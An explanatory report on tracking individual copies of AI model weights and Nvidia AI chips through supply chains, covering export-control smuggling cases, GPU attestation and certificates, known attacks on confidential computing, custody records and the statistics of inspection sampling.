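# Tracking Individual Copies of Model Weights and Licensed Compute from Producer to Deployer

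## What is tracked, and how tracking can fail

Tracking AI models and the chips they run on means identifying a particular copy or chip and following it from the company that made it (the producer) to whoever runs it (the deployer). AI developers do this to enforce their licences and to find out who leaked a model. Governments want tracking to help enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many of those chips have reached China anyway.

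### Weights, chips and computing time

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, stored in one or more files. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model, or train it further, without the producer's knowledge. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits (quantisation) shrinks the 140 gigabytes to 35, usually with little loss of quality.

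An AI chip is a processor that carries out many multiplications at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 and the newer B200 from the Blackwell generation. A typical server holds eight. Because generations differ in speed, analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. By this measure, an A100, from 2020, counts as about 0.32 and a B200 as about 2.5.

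A compute allocation entitles its holder to a stated amount of time or work on chips that someone else operates. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days holds an allocation of 720,000 chip-hours. The customer logs in remotely, and the chips stay with the operator.

### From producer to deployer

Most customers of a commercial model never receive its weights. The producer places the weights file with a cloud host, and customers send requests and get answers back. Few organisations then hold the file, though copies remain in storage, in backups and in the memory of every server that runs it. Some customers, such as banks and ministries, insist on running the model on their own premises, so they receive the file, and the producer must rely on the contract and on whatever protection comes with the weights. Other producers post their weights in a public repository such as Hugging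 Face, where anyone can download, retrain and repost them. Tracking individual copies is then hopeless, but a producer may still want to know whether a model sold under another name descends from its own.

Chips take a longer route. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips, and a chip may travel for testing more than once before it reaches a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Server makers such as Gigabyte and Super Micro build the chips into machines. Those machines often pass through middlemen and distributors on the way to the end user, according to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, by Zhao, Wee and colleagues. The operator may sell the machines second-hand years later.

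Tracking can fail at any of these handovers. Smuggling usually starts with a lawful shipment to an approved buyer, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In one case the paper describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and shipped them to China after the inspection.

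Vetting buyers has a similar weakness. Server makers who buy from Nvidia at scale must show that their end customers have three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority owner, according to Financial Times reporting in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm now under US criminal investigation, began as the local unit of a Chinese game company, which Alice Huang bought and renamed in 2023. A buyer can acquire a corporate history along with the company. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.)

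Some chips disappear in transit without any buyer's involvement. Infobae's *Un tercio de la IA de China funcionaría con chips* (2026) reports that servers worth about $31 million disappeared in September 2025 on their way to a Texas data centre, and that the trailer was found empty near the port of Long Beach. Other chips are shipped under false papers. The 30 AI servers that Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026 had been declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

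For allocations, the chain is a series of contracts. A data centre's owner rents capacity to a cloud firm, which rents it to a customer or a reseller, who may rent it on again, and each party may know only the next one along. In The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the fund manager Stephen Wu describes chips in the Malaysian region of Johor that fully comply with US rules "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". US rules largely allowed this until November 2026, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute.

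### Diversion, copying and counterfeiting

Diversion happens when a chip, or time on it, reaches someone its licence or sale terms exclude. In November 2026 Gigabyte confirmed that it had delivered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer a year earlier, with export permits and a signed promise against resale to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace the rack to this first buyer, where its own records end. It is still unclear who moved the rack afterwards, and when.

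Copying means duplicating model weights without permission, as when someone at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a Mistral model online in early 2024.

A counterfeit is a chip or model that someone passes off as something it is not. US prosecutors allege that defendants in the Super Micro case tried to hide a diversion by showing auditors substitute servers with transferred labels. Counterfeiting and diversion can therefore overlap. A host can counterfeit a model by charging for a large one and answering from a smaller or more heavily quantised one.

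### Why chips and files need different methods

A chip can be in only one place at a time, so a chip in Shanghai is missing from Malaysia, and a count can reveal the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, therefore lists 50,000 as diverted or missing. The difference does not show where those GPUs went, but an investigator can ask about it.

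Copying a file leaves no such gap. The original stays where it was, the copy is identical, and an auditor who visits the deployer finds nothing wrong. Access logs might record the transfer, but only if the person copying the file used a system that keeps them.

A Malaysian case illustrates this difference, because a check on the chips' location would have found all of them where they were supposed to be. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data, used data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, and planned to take the finished models home. Tom's Hardware adds that the engineers' company had signed an earlier rental through a Singapore subsidiary, and that the data centre later asked it to register locally to avoid scrutiny.

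Chips are easiest to track by identity and location. Location is almost useless for tracking weights, so producers use marks and keys. A mark is a pattern in the weights or in the model's behaviour that makes a leaked copy recognisable, and perhaps traceable to one recipient. A key decrypts the file, so a producer who controls the key can limit which machines can run the model. Tracking rented computing time requires metering usage and reliably identifying the customer.

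### Hashes, signatures, certificates and false accusations

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A deployer who downloads a 140-gigabyte model can check whether it arrived intact by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the producer published. Comparing hashes cannot identify a stolen model that has been altered, because quantising the model or retraining it for a minute produces an unrelated hash.

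A producer can use a digital signature to vouch for a file. The producer signs the file's hash with a private key and publishes the matching public key so that anyone can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. It does not prevent copying, because a pirated copy carries the same valid signature as the original.

A checker learns whose public key it has from a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a given company or chip. A chip's maker generates or registers a secret device key at manufacture and signs a certificate for the matching public key. To identify the chip later, a checker sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its device key, and the checker verifies the signature against the certificate. The number must be new each time so that an impostor can't replay an old answer. The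 check fails if someone extracts the device key or if the issuer issues an incorrect certificate. Even when it works, it establishes only which chip answered, not where the chip is or who is using it.

Marks and resemblance tests give statistical answers instead, so they have a false-accusation rate, the probability that a test wrongly identifies an innocent recipient or an unrelated model. Even a low rate makes false accusations likely when a test is repeated many times. Suppose a producer finds a leaked copy and tests it against 1,000 innocent customers, with a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly identifying each. If the errors are independent, the chance of accusing at least one innocent customer is 63 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent requires a rate of about one in 100,000 per customer. The problem is worse when scanning a public repository. If 100 of a million models are really copies,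 and the test catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about 1,000 of the roughly 1,095 flagged models are not copies.

### How many chips have reached China

Researchers estimate how many chips have been diverted by extrapolating from known cases, because no count exists. Their estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling they assume went undetected.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covers only 2024. It simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, front companies posing as cloud providers buy large lots from server makers or chipmakers and re-export some of the chips. The simulation repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and tallies the outcomes. The paper also reports 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock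 of around 100,000 H100s, but calls that data patchy and likely unreliable.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS median for 2024. News of a single case, Super Micro, raised its 2025 median by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The total counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100, although some are older A100s. Epoch AI adjusts for this and converts the 140,000 chips to about 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to roughly 415,000.

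Epoch AI's own estimate is the most detailed and uses two methods, one based on diversion cases and the other on resale. For the first, Epoch adds up alleged cases (about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents), discounts them for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its median for that share is 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, so each confirmed chip represents four smuggled chips at the median and 1.25 at the top of the range. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the yearly volume of each (204 to 12,000 chips), and scales up for chips that bypass the sellers. This gives 700,000. The published figure is a weighted blend of the two results.

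| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1,345,000 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90%) |
| Epoch AI, as a chip count | through 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

These three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk builds on CNAS and Epoch's resale model follows the CNAS approach. Epoch's blended range is also narrower than the range of either estimate it combines, partly because averaging narrows it, as Epoch acknowledges. Some of the same cases are used in both of those estimates. The order of magnitude, hundreds of thousands of chips, seems well supported, but the medians deserve much less confidence.

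Customs data provide a separate check on estimates based on counts of sellers or court cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If AI servers account for the whole gap, it would amount to about 100,000 chips through one country, at about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the largest case in Epoch's table. C4ADS (2026), from an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million and 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. C4ADS counts only what documents name explicitly, so it presents these figures as a minimum.

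Newer claims are higher. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the power rating of the chip alone. A full eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so if SemiAnalysis meant whole servers, 1.5 gigawatts would mean fewer than 1.2 million chips of that generation. The Information, as relayed in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*, attributes at least 240,000 chips since 2023 to the network around Megaspeed. If that is correct, Epoch's entry of 50,000 for the company is far too low.

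Nvidia disputes this account. It told Tom's Hardware that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent of controlled products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). But court cases cover only a small part of the problem. Epoch's tally of published allegations, which includes press investigations, exceeds 1 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting undetected smuggling.

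Press accounts often misreport these numbers. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) gives Epoch's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million as a number of GPUs, but the unit is H100-equivalents. Dollar figures are also confused. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* points out that the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment refers to an intermediary's purchases, while the shipments to China that prosecutors specifically describe total about $510 million.

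## Giving each chip an identity that cannot be moved

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China. The servers came from the Californian company Super Micro and contained restricted Nvidia chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the end user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff.

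Some of the same dummies were used again for a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. The Justice Department says that surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the dummies and their boxes. Reuters reporters Singh, Freifeld and Nellis describe the labels as coming off the real servers, which goes further than the department's wording. In both accounts, the aim was to show an inspector the real servers' serial numbers on the dummies.

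The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors charged each with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, the fourth being conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw denies the charges and goes on trial in March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its board's investigation found no evidence that current senior managers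 knew of the scheme, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

Checks of paperwork worked no better than the stickers. Super Micro's compliance team held shipments and began audits, but Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). An internal review in 2024 had examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although Gerut notes that the scheme was already running then, according to the prosecutors' dates.

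A printed serial number identifies the sticker. To identify the chip, an inspector needs something that only that chip can do.

### How a chip proves its identity

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can answer a challenge with a device key and also report the state of their firmware. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting traffic between the GPU and its software. It runs as follows:

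1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a device key into fuses on the GPU, which are tiny elements that can change state once and never change back. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key.
2. Nvidia issues the device certificate, which belongs to a chain of five. The chain leads up through a certificate for the provisioning authority and one for the GPU model to Nvidia's root certificate. The remaining one, at the bottom, covers the key that signs the GPU's reports.
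3. The verifier (the software doing the checking) collects the chain and checks each signature. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
4. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the number and 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
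6. The verifier checks the report's signature, downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the hashes. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The GPU signs the report with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware and certifies with the device key. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so tampered firmware can't sign under the old certificate. A register of chips should record the device identity, because an ordinary firmware update may change the attestation key.

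The fresh random number stops a dummy server from replaying an old answer, but a dummy with a network connection could still forward the number to the real server in Shanghai and pass back a validly signed reply. An inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the machine being inspected from the network before sending the number, or can check for it by timing the reply.

The producer can revoke a chip's identity after the sale. Nvidia's service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, so a verifier that accepts a stored response could miss a revocation from the past 24 hours. Adding a random number to the query forces a new response. Nvidia's software also displays a warning when it finds a hold, which is a revocation that the issuer can later lift. A producer could place a hold on chips that a buyer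 can't account for. But the chips would still compute, so revocation hurts a smuggler only if customers or service providers check for it.

All of this requires trusting Nvidia, which issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A verifier from another company may be less independent than it appears. Intel offers a service that checks a server's processor and GPU together, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for checking and returns an error if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A government that wanted an independent check would have to build its own verifier, and it would still have to trust that Nvidia had issued the certificates honestly.

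### Fuses and physical unclonable functions

A key stored in fuses stays in the silicon even when the chip has no power. This makes it reliable, but anyone with the right equipment can open the chip and read the key. Keys can also be stolen at the factory. If a machine outside the chip generates them, anyone who copies that machine's records can impersonate every chip it has handled.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip generate its key when needed instead of storing it. A PUF is a circuit whose behaviour depends on microscopic differences between chips that the factory can't control. A common type uses static memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells in a given chip settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip turns this pattern into a key, which disappears when the power goes off.

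The pattern is noisy, though. If each cell has a 5 percent chance of settling the wrong way, a 256-bit pattern contains about 13 errors on average and comes out without errors only once in about 500,000 starts. The factory therefore stores correction data on the chip, which must be enough to repair the errors without revealing the key. Heat and ageing cause further errors, so the designer has to leave a margin. A fused key needs far less error correction and margin.

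"Unclonable" also describes a design goal that PUFs don't always meet. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier and colleagues physically cloned a memory-based PUF by altering a second chip until it gave the same pattern. They worked on a simple microcontroller, and doing the same on a modern GPU would be much harder.

For tracking, the choice of design matters less than the certificate. With either design, the verifier sees only a signature and a certificate, the maker must register each chip before it leaves the factory, and the key is present in the chip during use. A PUF mainly helps against a thief who opens a chip while the power is off.

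*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a related method that needs no built-in key, so it could help with chips that lack one. It recognises an individual GPU by small differences in its memory timing. A tenant can run the test without special access to the machine, even on consumer Blackwell cards, which Nvidia's attestation doesn't cover. But a timing match is statistical, so before anyone relies on it in a dispute, they would need to know how often the method confuses two GPUs of the same model.

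### Moving a chip to another board or server

Workshops in China have moved RTX 4090 gaming chips from their original cards to new boards that fit in servers. Any serial number printed on the original card stays behind. A GPU with a device key in its silicon would give the same signed identity on the new board as on the old one.

Other parts of a server can have identities too. Some Nvidia systems include a security chip, called an external root of trust, that helps check the firmware at start-up. Nvidia gives each of these chips its own certificates, which lead back to an Nvidia root (NVIDIA, 2026). The BlueField-3 network processor has another certificate chain, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Nvidia writes one of the certificates in this chain into protected memory during production, and the processor generates others each time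 it starts.

A register that stores these identities together can detect a move. If a GPU reports its usual identity but the security chip and network processor around it are different, someone has put it in another machine. Nvidia's attestation results can also list the GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs, and these connections may change after a move.

GPUs often move for legitimate reasons, because technicians replace faulty ones and return repaired ones to different servers. A tracking scheme therefore needs a rule for repairs. For example, the operator could report each swap within a few days, identifying the GPU and both servers. An inspector would then have reason to ask about any unreported change. Without such a rule, an inspector at a large site would face a long list of changed GPU-server pairings and have no way to tell repairs from diversion.

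### Accepting delivery of an eight-GPU server

A data centre that orders a server with eight H100 plug-in cards should get the eight device identifiers directly from the producer, because a dishonest seller could supply a list that matches whatever cards are in the server.

The receiver unplugs all of the server's network connections, starts it from the receiver's own software, and sends each GPU a different random number. Nvidia's procedure runs inside a protected virtual machine, so the server also needs a processor that supports one. The receiver saves the GPUs' replies and checks them on another computer that can reach Nvidia's services.

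NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verifier returns for each GPU. They include whether the random number matches, whether the signature and certificates are valid, and whether the measurements match the reference values. They also include the hardware model, a unique identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. Debugging should be off, since it can give an outsider a way into the chip.

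| What is in the slot | Signed answer | Model | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The H100 that the producer listed | Valid | Correct | On the list |
| A different genuine H100 | Valid | Correct | Not on the list |
| An older A100 with an H100 label | None, or valid | Wrong, if given | Not on the list |
| A listed H100 with unapproved firmware | Measurements don't match | Correct | On the list |
| A dummy, or nothing | None | None | None |
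| A dummy that relays to the listed H100 elsewhere | Valid online, none once unplugged | Correct while online | On the list while online |

Now suppose that seven cards return valid answers and the eighth returns nothing. Six of the seven identifiers are on the producer's list, so the receiver can accept those cards. The seventh is a real H100 but not the one the producer shipped. The producer can look up who bought it, and two listed H100s are now unaccounted for. The card that returned nothing could be a dummy, an older model or broken. If it also fails in a slot where another card has just passed, the slot is not at fault, and a technician can then examine the card itself.

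The receiver should test all eight cards in the server, because testing only two at random would miss a single bad card three times in four.

The certificates in Nvidia's sample revocation answer contain the name GH100, the silicon Nvidia uses in the H100, the H200 and the slower H20, which it designed for China. If a report's model field gives only that name, the receiver can't tell which of the three products it describes. The receiver should therefore also check the memory (80 gigabytes on most H100s, 96 on the H20 and 141 on the H200) and run a standard calculation on all eight cards at once to see whether they reach the expected speed. The speed test also shows that the cards can compute as well as respond to queries.

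### Counterfeit and relabelled chips

Counterfeiters usually relabel a cheap part as a more expensive one. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. The committee described workshops in China that stripped used chips from discarded circuit boards, sanded off the markings and printed new ones.

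Fraudulent sellers have also loaded altered firmware onto old Nvidia graphics cards so that the buyer's computer identifies them as newer, better models. The problem was common enough that in 2018 the developers of GPU-Z, a free program that identifies graphics cards, added a warning for such fakes. A modern data-centre GPU is harder to disguise this way because it runs only firmware with a valid signature, and its model certificate comes from Nvidia, regardless of what the label or operating system shows.

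Smugglers relabel chips for the opposite reason, to make valuable hardware look unremarkable. In a Texas case, a defendant named Gong allegedly hired workers in warehouses around New York and New Jersey to replace Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Another defendant, Yuan, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs and gave US authorities false information about the GPUs' destination. Both were in custody in December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) says the complaint is only an allegation.

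A device key would expose either kind of relabelling, but only after someone installs the chip and switches it on, which a customs officer with a sealed box of GPUs can't do. Labels are therefore still useful in transit, as long as nobody treats them as proof. In a good scheme, the label carries a number that identifies the chip's record, and a signed response from the chip confirms that record once the chip is in a working server.

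### Older chips and extracted keys

Nvidia introduced confidential computing, the set of protections that includes this form of attestation, with the Hopper generation in 2022. Earlier chips have partial support at best. Nvidia's verifier accepts reports from the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, but an A100 lacks the full protections of an H100. Nvidia's monitoring service, NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although an H100 can attest through other tools. For chips already sold without a usable key, a register has to rely on labels, photographs, seals and perhaps timing tests.

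Even a well-protected key might be extracted. Nvidia does not claim that its protections withstand an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult on modern GPUs, with a high chance of destroying the chip, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to physical attack by well-resourced groups, possibly including governments, as an open problem.

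How much key extraction matters depends on what the attacker wants. A smuggler who wanted to replace 2,400 GPUs with convincing dummies would have to extract a different key from each one. If extraction usually destroys the GPU, few working GPUs would be left to smuggle. Having the dummies relay the inspector's questions to the real chips would be much cheaper. A government might still find it worthwhile to extract a few keys, for example to make a protected model run on hardware it controls.

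A producer can sometimes spot a copied key, because the same identity may appear in two places at once. This works only if both copies answer checks, and a smuggled chip may never do so. Stealing a signing key from the producer would be far worse than extracting the key from a single chip, because the thief could create valid certificates for any number of nonexistent chips. The producer could revoke the stolen key's certificate, but would then have to issue new certificates for all the genuine chips that depend on it.

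Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware used to check compliance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. For chips, this could mean a seal or sensor that shows whether someone has opened the package. This standard seems realistic, but only if inspectors visit, because someone has to see a broken seal to learn of the tampering.

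### Attacks published since 2025

Several teams have broken protections that GPU attestation relies on, mostly those in the server's main processor. Nvidia's system runs inside a virtual machine protected by an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into this virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these processors. Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, defeated the memory protection of Intel and AMD servers that use an older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server, which let the researchers forge the server's signed statements. TEE.fail, from the same group, did the same on newer Intel servers and also compromised AMD's protection. The group showed that a forged Intel statement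 could make a job appear to run under Nvidia's confidential computing when it had no such protection.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access to a server's memory, and AMD said it did not plan to fix TEE.fail. Nvidia said that physical security at the data centre reduces the risk. These replies make sense for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, but they are less reassuring for export controls, where the suspect may own the building and have unsupervised access to the machines for months.

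None of the three attacks extracted a GPU's device key, so an inspector can still use a signed answer to establish which GPU is responding, but has more reason to doubt any claim about the surrounding server. The attacks are a bigger problem for producers who want to release model weights only to protected servers, because they depend on the processor's statement as well as the GPU's.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the link between the processor and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the commands that cross this link but leaves some of the accompanying information readable. An attacker who controls the server could change that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Even with protection on, the GPU returned non-zero values from 1,042 of the roughly 4.2 million register locations the team read, and Nvidia has not documented what most of these registers do. The team reported its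 findings to Nvidia and asked why the exposed registers need to remain accessible. The weaknesses affect the privacy and integrity of a running job, and the team did not use them to forge a GPU's identity.

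## Keeping the custody record and checking it

An inspector can identify the chip in a slot from its signed answer. To find out whether that chip belongs there and which chips are missing from the building, the inspector needs a custody record, a log of who has held each chip, where, and from when.

### What the record holds

A usable record includes the identifier from the chip's device certificate, plus the printed serial numbers of the card and server for checks in transit. It names the owner, the operator if that is a different company, and the ultimate parent of each. It also holds the licence terms, such as whether the owner may resell the chip and which customers may not use it.

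The site has to be the building where the chip draws power, because a company's registered address can be almost meaningless. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary listed an address on the fifth floor of a Jakarta office block. Straits Times reporters found that the subsidiary was not on the building's tenant list and was using another company's office (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026).

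Each entry needs both the date of the event and the date somebody recorded it. An operator who reports a January resale in June, a week before an inspection, should have to explain the delay.

| Event | Who reports it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Seller and buyer, separately | The maker's list of device identifiers |
| Installation | Operator | A signed answer from every chip, and its rack position |
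| Resale | Old and new owner, separately | The new owner's licence and intended site |
| Repair | Operator and repairer | Identifiers of the chip removed and the chip fitted |
| Theft | Whoever held the chip | A police report, and a hold on the chip's certificate |
| Scrapping | Operator and recycler | The dead chip itself |

Buyers should have a deadline for installing chips after a sale. If the chips haven't returned signed responses to challenges within, say, 60 days of delivery, an inspector should visit. The easiest way to hide a diverted chip is to report it as scrapped, since a dead chip can't respond to a challenge and a recycler's receipt for 500 broken GPUs could be used to account for 500 working ones. One remedy is to require operators to keep scrapped chips until the next inspection.

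Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without being detected unless they also change every later hash. This does not prevent or reveal an entry that was false from the start.

### Who keeps it

The maker is the obvious keeper of the custody record because it issues the identities, though it may not know who owns each chip after the first sale. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, so its sales ledger may stop several owners short of the deployer. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a December 2024 report by The Information that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Nvidia would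 have had less need to request these checks if it had a complete custody record.

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is a partial remedy because it can report where each GPU is. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Enrolment is voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every user. A maker can also falsify or neglect its own record, and has a motive to do so because strict checks reduce its sales.

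A government can compel reports, combine the records of competing makers and punish lies. Governments already have parts of a registry. Malaysia has required permits to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips since July 2025. The US rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. But officials mostly record what traders declare, and each customs service sees only its own border. A full national registry would also show how many chips each company has and where, which rivals and foreign spies would like to know, so access must be restricted.

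The data-centre operator knows the most because it has the rack plans, repair tickets and electricity bills. But it is also the party an inspector is checking, and it can hide a diversion by leaving the old entries unchanged.

No single record keeper is good enough, so it is useful to compare records that different people wrote for different purposes. Even a lender's files can help. Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji* reports that the Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai appears in a public database because a company there pledged it as security for a 96 million yuan loan.

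### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't check every chip at every site, but a fairly small random sample goes a long way. Suppose that a share f of the chips on the record is missing, and that an inspector who looks for a missing chip recognises that it is missing with probability s. A single check then exposes a missing chip with probability fs, and n checks expose at least one with probability about

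1 − (1 − fs)^n

If a record lists 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, then f, the share missing, is 0.05. If the inspector makes each chip sign a fresh random number with the network unplugged, then s, the chance that checking a missing chip reveals the gap, is close to 1. The chance of finding no missing chips in 59 checks is 0.95^59, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The same 59 checks would be enough for a million chips with 5 percent missing, because the number needed depends on the share missing, not the total. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/(fs) checks. If a smuggler took only 50 of the 10,000 chips, the inspector would need about 600 checks.

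The result depends just as heavily on s:

| Chance of recognising a missing chip (s) | Result of 59 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 598 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 5,990 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

The bottom row applies to an inspector who checks for dummies like those in the Super Micro case only by reading labels. Reading all 10,000 labels would not reveal any of the dummies.

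The middle rows probably overstate the chance of detection. The formula treats the checks as independent, but if one dummy passes a test, others from the same workshop probably will too. If there is a 10 percent chance that the inspector's method works on these dummies, the chance of detection can't exceed 10 percent, however many items the inspector checks. Improving the test is therefore a better use of money than checking more items.

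The inspector must also draw the sample from the record rather than from the racks, because an inspector who picks servers at random in the hall will not discover that a recorded server is missing. A sample drawn from the record still cannot reveal a chip that was never recorded.

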